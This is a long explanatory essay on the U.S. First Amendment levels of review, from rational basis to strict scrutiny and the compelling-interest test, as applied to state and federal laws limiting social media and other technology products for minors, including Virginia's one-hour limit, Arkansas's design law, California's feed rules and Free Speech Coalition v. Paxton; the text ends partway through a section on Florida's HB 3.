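# Compelling interest as the legal threshold for limits on technology products, and its application to harms to children and to health

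## What "compelling interest" means and when the government must show it

In U.S. constitutional law, a compelling interest is a government aim important enough to justify restricting speech that the First Amendment protects. The phrase comes from Supreme Court opinions of the 1950s and 1960s about political dissent and civil rights. Judges now also apply it to laws on consumer technology. For example, a Virginia statute that took effect on January 1, 2026 requires social media platforms to limit users under sixteen to one hour a day on each app unless a parent changes the limit. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, sued. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the law while the case, *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), continues.

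What Virginia must prove to keep its law depends on how a court classifies the law. The state defends the limit as a reasonable rule about the time and manner of use, aimed at the apps' addictive features. NetChoice's lawyer, Paul Taske, compares it to rationing books, arguing that Virginia "cannot force you to read a book in one-hour chunks". Virginia would have to prove very little if the limit were an ordinary product safety rule. But if the limit restricts speech based on subject matter, the state must prove that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

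### When a product rule needs no compelling interest

The First Amendment bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that bar to the states. It does not bind companies. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group that opposes age limits on social media, points out that platforms may restrict their users' posts in ways that government may not. Instagram could choose to sign every teenager out after an hour without raising a First Amendment question, but a state order requiring it to do so would raise one.

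Most product rules don't require the government to show a compelling interest. A standard for car brakes or a ban on lead in toy paint doesn't restrict speech, so it faces only rational-basis review, under which a law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), described this as the minimum that all legislation must satisfy. Courts uphold a law if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could supply a rational basis for it. A manufacturer who challenges the brake standard must therefore show that no plausible reason supports it. The state need not produce any studies, so legislatures can regulate many dangerous products on the suspicion of harm.

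Some laws fall in between, because they regulate conduct and burden speech only as a side effect. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Supreme Court has reviewed these laws less consistently, sometimes applying a middle level of review and sometimes one close to rational basis.

### The three levels of review

When a law burdens protected speech, the level of review normally depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message, while a content-neutral law burdens speech regardless of them.

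Two Supreme Court cases that the Virginia judge compared show the difference between content-based and content-neutral laws. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a town required permits for outdoor signs but exempted several categories, including political signs. Officials had to read a sign to know which rule applied, so the Court held the ordinance content-based even though it favored no party or opinion. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a state barred people from standing on the sidewalk close to an abortion clinic, with exceptions for patients, staff and passers-by. Anyone else broke the law by standing there, even in silence, so the Court held it content-neutral. The Court reviews content-based laws more strictly because they are more likely to drive particular ideas out of public debate.

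| | Rational-basis review | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | No burden on protected speech | Content-neutral burden on speech | Content-based restriction of speech |
| Who carries the burden | The challenger | The government | The government |
| How weighty the aim must be | Legitimate | Important, and unrelated to suppressing speech | Compelling |
| How close the fit must be | Reasonable relation to the aim | No substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | Least restrictive means of achieving the aim |

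Historically, the First Amendment has not protected a few kinds of speech, including obscenity, defamation, fraud and incitement, and laws that restrict only those kinds of speech also receive only rational-basis review.

The level of scrutiny can decide a case, as it did in *Paxton*. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual material harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in keeping pornography from minors, but it blocked the law because Texas had not shown that its method was the least restrictive one; the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The U.S. Supreme Court then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that minors have no right to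 this material and that the age check burdens adults only incidentally. It declined to use strict scrutiny partly because, in its view, that test works only if it is fatal to almost every law reviewed under it.

Under strict scrutiny the government must prove both that its interest is compelling and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, so doubt about either counts against the government. This burden matters early in a case because challengers to technology laws usually ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case continues. The challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. In speech cases the likelihood of winning usually matters most.

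Although the challenger formally has the burden when seeking a preliminary injunction, the government's burden at trial carries over in practice. When the Supreme Court reviewed a preliminary injunction against a federal internet-pornography law in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), it asked whether the government had shown that it was likely to satisfy strict scrutiny. The government had failed to do so because it had not ruled out filtering software as an equally good alternative. A state may have little time to make this showing. Virginia filed its defense of the one-hour limit 32 days after NetChoice sued. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about the final outcome. The judge in the Virginia case found the law "likely" unconstitutional, and a fuller record could still change the result.

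### Where the test came from

Judges created the compelling interest test, which the Constitution does not mention. *The Origin of the Compelling State Interest Test and Strict Scrutiny* (Siegel, 2006) dates the test's first appearance in First Amendment litigation to 1957, the year the Supreme Court decided *Sweezy v. New Hampshire*. The state legislature had ordered an investigation of subversive activities. According to the National Constitution Center, Sweezy refused to answer some of the attorney general's questions about his political involvement and about a lecture at the state university. The Court ruled for Sweezy, and Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in a separate opinion that a state needed a compelling interest to intrude on political liberty in this way.

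At first the phrase did not always set a demanding standard. In *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*, Fallon (2007) finds several cases from the 1950s in which the Court spoke of a "compelling" interest but weighed the interests rather deferentially and ruled for the government. The standard became stricter in cases about the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization that Southern officials were trying to expose or obstruct. In *Bates v. City of Little Rock* (1960), the Court refused to let the city force a local NAACP branch to hand over its membership list.

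*NAACP v. Button* (1963) combined the two parts of the modern test in a speech case. The Court held that Virginia could not apply its ban on lawyers soliciting clients to the NAACP. It wrote that only "a compelling state interest" could justify limiting First Amendment freedoms, and that "precision of regulation" was essential where those freedoms were at stake. The demand for precision was an early form of narrow tailoring, the requirement that a restriction fit its aim.

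The historians Siegel and Fallon disagree about the origin and purpose of strict scrutiny. Siegel holds that it began in First Amendment law and spread to cases about racial and other discrimination by the end of the 1960s. Fallon thinks it emerged in several fields at nearly the same time, with no single source. This difference matters little for speech law, since both accounts have the elements of the test in place by 1963. The disagreement about purpose matters more. Siegel argues that the test began as a way to weigh costs against benefits, not to expose bad motives. Fallon finds both uses in later practice, along with a third, all expressed in the same words. Some opinions permit an infringement only to avert a catastrophe or something close to one. Others use the test to uncover a forbidden purpose. Still others do little more than weigh the two sides, slightly favoring the right at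 stake.

A time limit on an app would probably fail under the first version, because heavy scrolling is not a catastrophe in that sense. It would probably survive under the version that looks for a forbidden purpose, if the legislature was worried about teenagers' mental health. The outcome would depend mainly on the evidence of harm and on what else the state could have tried only under the weighing version.

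### What counts as compelling

Judges write "compelling state interest" or "compelling governmental interest", and both forms appear in *Paxton*. "Compelling societal interest" is a phrase from policy debate, not a legal standard. The difference matters because a government in court has to name the aim of a particular law and defend that law as a means to it, even if many people agree that the product harms society.

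The encyclopedia entry *compelling state interest*, from the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, lists public health and safety, the control of violent crime, national security and military necessity as examples of compelling interests. An aim can sound respectable and still not qualify. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a religious freedom case, the Supreme Court held that the state's interest in two more years of compulsory schooling was not strong enough to override the beliefs of Amish parents.

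The Court has no general definition of a compelling interest, and Fallon complains in particular that it has never settled how broadly a government may describe its interest. When a state invokes the protection of children, Fallon asks, "protecting how many children from precisely what?" The answer affects both parts of the test. If Virginia calls its aim "protecting children", the aim is clearly compelling, but an hourly limit on certain apps looks like a crude way to pursue it. If Virginia calls its aim "reducing the time that under-sixteens spend on social media", the limit fits almost perfectly, but a judge may well wonder whether so narrow an aim is compelling.

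### Winning on the interest and losing on the fit

States usually choose the broad description. In Virginia's case, NetChoice conceded that the state has an interest in protecting children, and the judge found that interest compelling on the evidence before her. She still blocked the law because it restricted more speech than necessary and less restrictive means appeared to be available. She thought it would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, again because it was poorly tailored. In a heading of its appeal brief, Virginia (2026) similarly wrote that the court found a compelling state interest "but still enjoins the law". A divided appeals court declined to lift the block in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026).

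Virginia was one of many states to regulate minors' use of social media. *Content Neutrality for Kids*, a *Harvard Law Review* note, counted at least sixteen states with such laws as of October 2025. All but one of the federal trial courts that had considered these laws found that they likely violated the First Amendment.

Appeals court rulings have since made that record less one-sided. *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held Ohio's parental-consent law subject to strict scrutiny. Yet the court overturned the block on that law in June 2026, reasoning that it "precisely targets" the problem, according to *Federal Appeals Court Overturns Block on Ohio's Parental Consent Law* (Cortright, 2026). In October 2026, an appeals court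 let Florida enforce its ban on social media accounts for children under 14. *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (Free Speech Center, 2026) quotes the court's view that the law likely burdens speech "in a content-neutral manner". On that view, strict scrutiny does not apply, so Florida does not need a compelling interest. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and Georgia, also rejected a challenge to Georgia's law that month, according to *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (Reason, 2026).

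Legislators drafting a limit on a technology product, and judges reviewing it, therefore have several questions to answer before and after asking whether the government's interest is compelling. The order matters because a law that does not burden speech at all needs only a rational basis, and most of the later questions then no longer apply.

1. Does the limit restrict speech, or only some function of the product that expresses nothing?
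2. If it restricts speech, which level of review applies?
3. Which interest does the government assert (the protection of children, adult health, the working of public institutions), and is it weighty enough?
4. What evidence shows that the product causes the harm?
5. Could a narrower restriction achieve the same aim?
6. Could a health warning or a suit for damages take the place of a restriction?
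7. Does the challenger attack the whole law or only its application to one company, and does that change who wins?

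## Deciding whether a limit on a product restricts speech

A social media app carries its users' posts, ranks them, counts likes, sends alerts and records what each person watches. A limit on one of these functions raises a First Amendment question only if it restricts speech. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a company must first make a plausible claim that the law infringes its speech rights, and only then must the government justify the law.

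### Tests for conduct and for side effects on speech

The First Amendment covers some conduct, such as flag burning, as well as words. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court does not treat conduct as speech merely because someone wants to express an idea by it. The activity must be "sufficiently imbued with elements of communication". The Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games pass this test. A company can't turn a design choice into speech just by saying that the design reflects its values.

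A law aimed at conduct can burden speech as a side effect. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court applied a test close to today's intermediate scrutiny and upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. A rule on product design may therefore have to pass that test even if its drafters never considered speech.

In cases about technology products, judges have often asked what the company would have to change in order to comply. A federal court in northern California asked this about each app feature in turn in 2023, in the consolidated lawsuits that accuse social media companies of designing addictive products. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the companies could be liable for failing to provide ways to report child sexual abuse material, because better reporting would not change what speech they distribute. It dismissed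 the claims about the timing and clustering of the platforms' own notifications, because complying would require the companies to change when and how much they publish. About 2,400 of these suits were pending in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let them proceed. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that the Ninth Circuit did so without ruling on Section 230, a separate federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

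### The Arkansas law on harmful designs

Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 prohibits a social media platform from using any "design, algorithm, or feature" that it knows, or should know with reasonable care, causes a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide, or become or stay addicted to the platform. The act names almost no specific features. The attorney general can sue, and prosecutors can charge willful violations as misdemeanors. NetChoice challenged the law, and Judge Timothy Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas blocked it in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

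Brooks read the law as regulating "pretty much everything a social media platform does", including search, private messages, photo filters and the position of the "delete account" button. He therefore had to sort its lawful applications from its unlawful ones. Arkansas offered only two examples of lawful applications. One was a method of notifying users, which he thought was probably protected speech. The other was a Snapchat filter that encourages fast driving, which causes none of the four harms in the statute.

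He also pointed out that users, as well as platforms, have speech rights at stake. A company may express nothing when it delivers a private message, but a law that made it censor users' messages about marijuana would still violate the users' rights. So even if a state proves that a feature is not the company's speech, limiting that feature may still restrict users' speech.

**Infinite scroll and autoplay.** Brooks thought that Arkansas could probably ban infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. He reasoned that the feature expresses hardly anything, and that users who had to click for the next page could still easily reach the same posts. The click would also serve the state's aim by giving them a moment to stop. He applied the same reasoning to autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. But he said this while blocking the addiction provision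 as a whole, so his remarks help a state less than a ruling upholding a ban on either feature would.

**Likes and other social feedback.** The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas treated likes, shares and comments differently from infinite scroll, even though it considered them part of a more important cause of addiction. Psychologists call this kind of feedback an intermittent variable reward, because a person who checks an app can't predict when a reward will come or how large it will be, as with a slot machine. Unlike infinite scroll, which is a function of the software, this feedback comes from other people. The court reasoned that banning it because some users become addicted would burden the speech of the many who do not. This reasoning gives Arkansas more freedom to ban infinite scroll, which probably contributes less to addiction.

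California tried a milder rule, which kept the like button but hid the number of likes from minors by default. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a Ninth Circuit opinion, held that this was probably unconstitutional too. The rule singled out one kind of information about a post, so the court considered it content-based and applied strict scrutiny. The same opinion upheld a default setting that lets only a minor's existing contacts see and answer the minor's posts. That setting also restricts speech, but it applies whatever the posts say, so the court applied only intermediate scrutiny.

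Courts have been fairly consistent about notifications. Brooks and the court handling the consolidated lawsuits both leaned toward protecting them. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked a California rule against notifying minors at night and during school hours in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), and the state did not appeal that part. A notification is a message, so a rule about its timing restricts when a company may speak. The state will probably have to defend a night-time limit as a restriction on speech, even if legislators see it as a matter of sleep.

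Courts have accepted limits on collecting data more readily than limits on using it. The Congressional Research Service describes a Texas case in which the trial court found that a ban on collecting personal information and location data did not burden speech. In another case, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin applied only rational-basis review to a limit on obtaining personal information from motor vehicle records. Under *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), however, a limit on how a company uses information it already holds can restrict the company's speech. This matters for recommendation systems, which depend on using data about the viewer.

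### Recommendation feeds after *Moody*

Judges have disagreed most about recommendation features. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. Texas, for example, prohibited platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The Supreme Court compared a platform's main feed with a newspaper. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it had struck down a law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, because deciding what to print is the editor's job. Facebook and YouTube make similar choices when they apply their written standards to decide which posts appear in a feed and in what order. The Court held that these choices are expression, though it returned both cases to the lower courts to examine more fully what the laws covered. It did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny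 applied.

In a footnote, the *Moody* majority said it did not address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", with no content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence also raised the question of what would follow if an algorithm automatically showed each user whatever it predicted the user would like. She was concerned that technology can weaken the connection between human judgment and what the platform does. That concern could also apply to chatbot output.

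California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act tests this exception. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not use information about a minor or the minor's device to choose or rank users' posts for that minor. The law exempts material that the minor expressly requests, and platforms may still remove posts that break their rules. NetChoice's first challenge to the feed limits failed because, as Nelson explained, whether the limits restrict speech depends on how each company's feed works. A feed may express the platform's own message or only reflect users' preferences back to them. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and submitted evidence about their systems.

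In August 2026 Judge Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed limits, finding that the companies had not shown their personalized feeds to be expressive. He divided making a feed into two steps. First, a company filters out posts that violate its rules. He considered this expression, because a platform that excludes hate speech conveys that hate speech is bad. The company then ranks the remaining posts. Meta's models estimate the probability that a particular user will like an item, comment on it or watch it to the end, and the system combines these estimates into a single score.

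Davila found no message in that second part. A user sees cat videos because she has watched cat videos before, regardless of what Meta's executives think of cats. The companies replied that they were telling users "you will find this interesting". In Davila's view, that sentence doesn't specify its subject, which the user's own data supplies. The companies' argument was not helped by the fact that their engineers had chosen the system's goals. He left open whether more evidence could change the result.

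In the *Moody* litigation, Judge Robert Hinkle drew a different conclusion from the same footnote. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) quotes his order. Florida argued that algorithms choose posts according to viewing habits, without human involvement. Hinkle answered that people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. He called this "mixed curation" and held that the First Amendment applies to it. He noted that the Supreme Court had protected editorial judgments "influencing" a feed and had not required them to determine the whole feed. Barrett had joined the footnote, which discussed the platforms' standards.

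The two results can coexist, because Florida's law interferes with the platforms' standards while California's leaves them alone. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, since Hinkle looks at the feed as a whole and Davila looks at each step. Davila's approach has two weak points. The *Moody* majority knew that ranking usually follows a user's interests and past activity, and it protected the feeds anyway. In *Hurley* (1995), a parade case that Davila discusses, the Supreme Court said that expression does not need a narrow message to qualify for protection. In his favor, the footnote would mean little if a single content rule made an entire feed speech, because every large platform has content rules.

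Even if a feed is not the company's speech, it delivers other people's speech to teenagers. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, makes this argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, similarly objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material efficiently. Davila answered that they can still search for it. That is a fair answer for teenagers who know what to look for, but less so for those who wouldn't think to search.

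How much this matters depends on what replaces the personalized feed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas compared a ban on all ranking algorithms to making a library shelve its books at random. But Brooks also thought a state might be able to ban algorithms that rank mainly by viewing time, such as TikTok's, with little burden on most users, who could follow accounts or topics instead. California's law is closer to this narrower ban, although it covers far more personal data than viewing time. Davila declined to suspend the feed limits during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies asked the appeals court to suspend them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

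### Does regulating "design, not content" avoid the problem?

Arkansas argued that Act 901 would make a platform liable for harm caused by its design, regardless of which posts the design displayed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas tested this argument with an example. Someone who searches YouTube for how to tie a noose first sees a crisis line and a warning. Suppose YouTube later recommended noose videos to this person, as it recommends cat videos to people who search for cats. YouTube should know that this could contribute to a suicide, so Act 901 might make it liable. To avoid liability, YouTube would have to treat the two searches differently because of their subject.

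Brooks therefore considered the provisions on drugs, eating disorders and suicide content-based. The state supported this view in its brief, where its examples of forbidden features included an algorithm "pushing certain types of content". He assumed that the addiction provision was content-neutral, but it failed as well, because it would have denied a feature to all users, including adults, if the feature addicted some of them.

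Iorio (2026), in *To protect kids online, don't ban them from social media. Regulate design*, disagrees that such harms are mainly about content. Iorio works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California's law in court. She describes a teenager with a poor body image whose feed keeps showing posts that make it worse, because the system detects that they hold the teenager's attention. Another teenager scrolls compulsively through absurd memes and becomes anxious or depressed. In both cases, she argues, the cause is a system that profiles children to maximize their time online. A state could prohibit that profiling without removing any posts.

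Her argument works better for the memes than for the body-image posts. If a teenager is harmed by losing sleep or time, it may not matter much what the posts are about. But the teenager who saw the body-image posts would probably suffer less if the same system had learned that she liked gardening. Some harms arise only through what a user sees, as when someone finds a drug seller through a recommended post. Less profiling might make such encounters rarer, but a law that holds the company responsible for the outcome gives it a reason to suppress the posts.

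Drafters can check whether a company could follow a rule without considering what posts say or show. Removing infinite scroll, or no longer using viewing time to rank posts, meets that test, but working out which recommendations may cause an eating disorder does not. A rule that meets the test is less likely to be content-based, but it may still restrict speech. For example, judges have treated a limit on nighttime notifications as a burden on speech, although a company can stop sending them without reading them. Drafters also have to ask whether the same speech would still reach the same people about as easily. It clearly would without infinite scroll and clearly wouldn't under a ban on likes, while the effect of limits on personalized feeds is disputed. Iorio herself doubts that Florida can defend a law that counts livestreaming and all personalized feeds among its addictive features.

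Arkansas has also compared social media with gambling, in a brief defending Act 900, another 2025 law, which would make platforms regulate minors' access. But *Response in Opposition to Preliminary Injunction* (2026) concedes that gambling always involves a wager, whereas social media can be "a vital outlet for minors to engage in speech". That concession supports limits on particular features better than limits on the whole product. Brooks blocked Act 900 too, in April 2026, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026).

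After the ruling on Act 901, NetChoice's *Court Sides With Free Speech and Parents* accused Arkansas of presenting censorship as "safety". That accusation fits the provisions on suicide and eating disorders better than it fits infinite scroll, which Brooks thought the state could probably ban. In October 2026, NetChoice argued on appeal that Arkansas's social media laws violate the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). Even if NetChoice wins, Brooks's reasoning would leave room for a narrower Arkansas law banning infinite scroll and autoplay by name.

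## Finding which level of court review applies

Courts choose the level of review mainly by reading the statute, so one clause in a definition can decide how much the state has to prove. Suppose Arkansas banned infinite scroll by name but exempted sports sites. A judge who thought the ban burdened speech would have a reason to apply strict scrutiny, because the exemption depends on a site's subject.

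### The rule from *Reed*

A law is content-based if it openly treats speech differently because of its topic or message, and courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law even if the legislators meant no harm. Even ordinary sign rules can meet this definition, as *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* shows. The Arizona town let signs with ideological messages measure up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A small church with no building wanted to advertise the time and place of its Sunday services, but signs of that kind could measure only six square feet and go up no more than 12 hours before the service. Nobody showed that the town disliked the church, and the Supreme Court said that the town's motive made no difference.

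A neutrally worded law can still face the stricter test. Under *Reed*, such a law is content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or if the government adopted it because of disagreement with the message.

In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court narrowed the rule. Austin, Texas, allowed digital signs for businesses on the same site but not for anything located elsewhere. An inspector had to read a sign to know whether it was allowed, but the Court held the restriction content-neutral because the message mattered only for establishing a location. The Congressional Research Service explains that a law may take content into account "only in service of" drawing neutral lines, provided it has no content-based purpose. A rule that requires a company to look at posts may therefore face strict scrutiny, but not necessarily.

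### Which services a law covers

Social media laws seldom mention topics in their rules. Topics usually appear in the coverage definition, which determines which services must comply. Challengers argue that a content-based definition makes the whole law content-based, so even a neutral rule in it must pass strict scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service, several trial courts have agreed when a law exempts sites by the type of material they carry. Virginia's one-hour limit faced strict scrutiny because it exempts services that consist mainly of news, sports or entertainment.

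Judges disagree about whether a definition is content-based if it mentions no excluded topic but covers only services where people interact socially. A federal trial court held that the definition in Utah's 2024 law on minors' accounts was content-based because it separated sites where users "interact socially with each other" from sites for such things as news, sports, commerce and games. The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view of a similar Florida definition in 2025, calling social media "a form of expression, not a subject matter".

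A definition like Utah's covers a clip from a basketball game when a teenager shares it on Instagram but not when the league posts it on its own website. The subject is the same in both places and only the way people share it differs, which favors the Eleventh Circuit's reading. The Utah court's reading is more persuasive for a friend's holiday photos or news of a breakup, which rarely appear outside social platforms. A law that covers only those platforms will heavily burden that kind of speech, even if its wording is neutral.

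The question matters to Congress as well as the states. A 2023 federal law defines social media as a service used mainly to interact with other users' content, and several pending bills have similar definitions. If the Utah court is right, any speech restriction that uses these definitions could face strict scrutiny from the start.

A law that covers only services likely to attract children may count as content-based. The Sixth Circuit held that Ohio's definition was content-based because applying it required looking at a site's content. The Ninth Circuit was less certain about a California law with a comparable test. It said some companies might have to review their material to find out whether it appeals to children, but others might be covered regardless of what they publish. A drafter who wants the lighter test would do better to define coverage by a site's number of young users than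 by whether content such as cartoons would appeal to them.

### The Texas age check in *Paxton*

The U.S. Supreme Court did not apply strict scrutiny to the Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, even though the law was plainly about content. Under H.B. 1181, enacted in 2023, sexual material is harmful to minors if it is designed to appeal to a minor's prurient interest, shows sexual acts or anatomy in a way that is patently offensive with respect to minors, and lacks serious value for minors. A covered website must check each visitor's age with government identification or with transactional data, such as mortgage or employment records. A site that breaks the rule risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors access the material as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws when the Court ruled.

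In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court allowed states to stop minors from buying material of this kind. It had already refused, in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), to let a state keep adults from reading whatever was unsuitable for children. A web page with such material is therefore protected speech for a 30-year-old reader but not for a 15-year-old.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, started from the state's power to keep sexual material from the 15-year-old. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of exercising it, such as asking for proof of age. Shops ask for it before selling alcohol, and most states require it for in-person sales of sexual material. The challengers conceded that these in-person checks were "almost surely" constitutional. Thomas concluded that adults' right to see the material does not include a right to avoid proving their age. In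 his view, the age check burdens adults only as a side effect of regulating unprotected activity, so it receives intermediate scrutiny.

Thomas also worried that the in-person checks might not survive strict scrutiny, though the challengers were confident they would. Texas had asked for rational-basis review. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because the law burdens adults' rights and because intermediate scrutiny helps courts catch legislatures that disguise censorship with a respectable purpose.

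Four earlier decisions seemed to support strict scrutiny instead. The Court had applied it to a federal ban on indecent telephone messages in *Sable* (1989), a ban on indecent material online in *Reno* (1997), limits on sexual cable channels in *Playboy* (2000) and the internet-pornography law in *Ashcroft* (2004). The government lost each time. Thomas wrote that all four cases were different because those laws had banned both adults and minors from seeing the material, while the Texas law only required adults to prove their age.

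The distinction is weakest for *Ashcroft*. The law in that case let a website defend itself by showing that it had checked its visitors' ages, which is close to what Texas requires. Thomas answered that the defense was available only after a prosecution had begun, so cautious publishers would censor themselves to avoid being prosecuted.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She thought the case was simple because Texas defined the speech by its sexual content, that speech is protected for adults, and the law made it harder for them to reach. In her view, a burden on speech is incidental when a law targets something else, as the draft-card law did in *O'Brien*, but H.B. 1181 targets only speech. She also considered the burden real, because adults must reveal their identity and their interest in pornography to a website that might leak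 or sell the information.

Kagan accepted that shielding children from this material is a compelling interest, and she thought the law might survive strict scrutiny if Texas could show that nothing less restrictive would work as well. She objected to excusing the state from showing this. Her objection reflected a disagreement with Thomas about strict scrutiny itself, which he regarded as useful only if almost every law fails it. The Sixth Circuit's Ohio decision gives Kagan's view some support, because the court applied strict scrutiny and still lifted the block on the state's law.

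The choice of test affected the result. The challengers in *Paxton* argued that other methods would protect children better, an argument that had succeeded in *Ashcroft*, and that minors would find sexual material on sites the law did not cover. Neither argument defeated the statute, because the U.S. Supreme Court held that under intermediate scrutiny a state need not choose the least restrictive means and may leave some sources of the harm unregulated.

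### How far *Paxton* reaches

*Paxton* depends on the premise that minors have no right to see the restricted material. That isn't true of social media, where most of what a 15-year-old sees is speech she has a constitutional right to see. A state that requires age checks for Instagram can't argue that it is only enforcing a lawful ban on unprotected speech, so Thomas's reason for choosing intermediate scrutiny doesn't apply.

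Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the *Paxton* majority, seems to have thought the decision did not settle the matter for all age checks. In August 2025, less than two months after the decision, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued. Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote separately that the law was likely unconstitutional under the Court's precedents.

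Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, fear that *Paxton* will not stay confined to pornography. Their site warned in 2025 that it probably would not, and treated the Ohio decision of June 2026 as proof that age checks and parental consent were spreading. The Ohio case is imperfect evidence of this, because the Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and so did not adopt *Paxton*'s central holding.

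Another part of the decision, on how loosely a law may fit its purpose under intermediate scrutiny, is easier to apply to other laws. A court that finds a social media law content-neutral for some other reason will apply intermediate scrutiny and can follow *Paxton* on the question of fit. States therefore benefit from the case even where its reasoning about minors and pornography is irrelevant.

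### Singling out one platform

A law can also single out one company without mentioning any topic. Congress did this in 2024, when it barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to TikTok. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied.

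TikTok argued that a law naming a single speaker must meet strict scrutiny. The Court said strict scrutiny applies to such a law only if the choice of speaker reflects a preference about what the speaker says. Congress was instead concerned that the Chinese government could obtain personal data on some 170 million American users. TikTok's size and its exposure to a foreign government justified the special treatment, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. The fact that other apps also collect large amounts of data did not invalidate the law.

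This helps a state that wants to regulate social media but not streaming services, provided that it can name a feature of social media, other than the posts, that explains the difference. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they did not decide whether the 2024 law's exemption for apps used mainly for product or travel reviews was content-based, as TikTok argued. That is the open question that matters most for coverage definitions. The exemption is part of the law's general rules for other foreign-controlled apps, and it did not affect TikTok's case because Congress had named TikTok directly.

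### Two levels of review within one California law

The Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) shows that different parts of one statute can receive different levels of review. NetChoice first argued that the act's coverage definition targeted sites for facilitating social interaction. If that argument had succeeded, every provision would have faced strict scrutiny. It failed because the act covers services that personalize feeds with information from users, "including, but not limited to" social media platforms. The Congressional Research Service notes that those words distinguish the California law from Utah's. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether a definition limited to social interaction would be content-based.

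The court could then examine each provision separately. That is why the rule on like counts failed under strict scrutiny while, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025), the private mode for minors' accounts passed intermediate scrutiny.

The level of review depended on whether a rule singled out one kind of information, as the rule on likes did. If it had depended on the size of the burden, private mode would have received the stricter review, because it prevents a 15-year-old's poem from reaching anyone outside her existing contacts. Hiding the likes removes only the number beneath the poem.

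California could reasonably argue that it hides the count whatever the post is about, and so favors no topic. The rule does look neutral if the speech at issue is the post. But the Ninth Circuit treated the count itself as a message, which the state had suppressed because of what it tells people. A law meant to reduce the pressure of social approval is therefore harder to defend, at least in the western states, than one meant to keep strangers away from children.

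### Florida's ban on accounts for young children

Florida's HB 3 goes further than any of California's default settings. It bans accounts for children under 14 on the platforms it covers and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The law names no platforms or topics. It covers platforms that use algorithms and have at least one addictive feature, such as autoplay, infinite scroll or visible like counts. At least 10% of a platform's users under 16 must also spend an average of two hours a day or more on it, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*.

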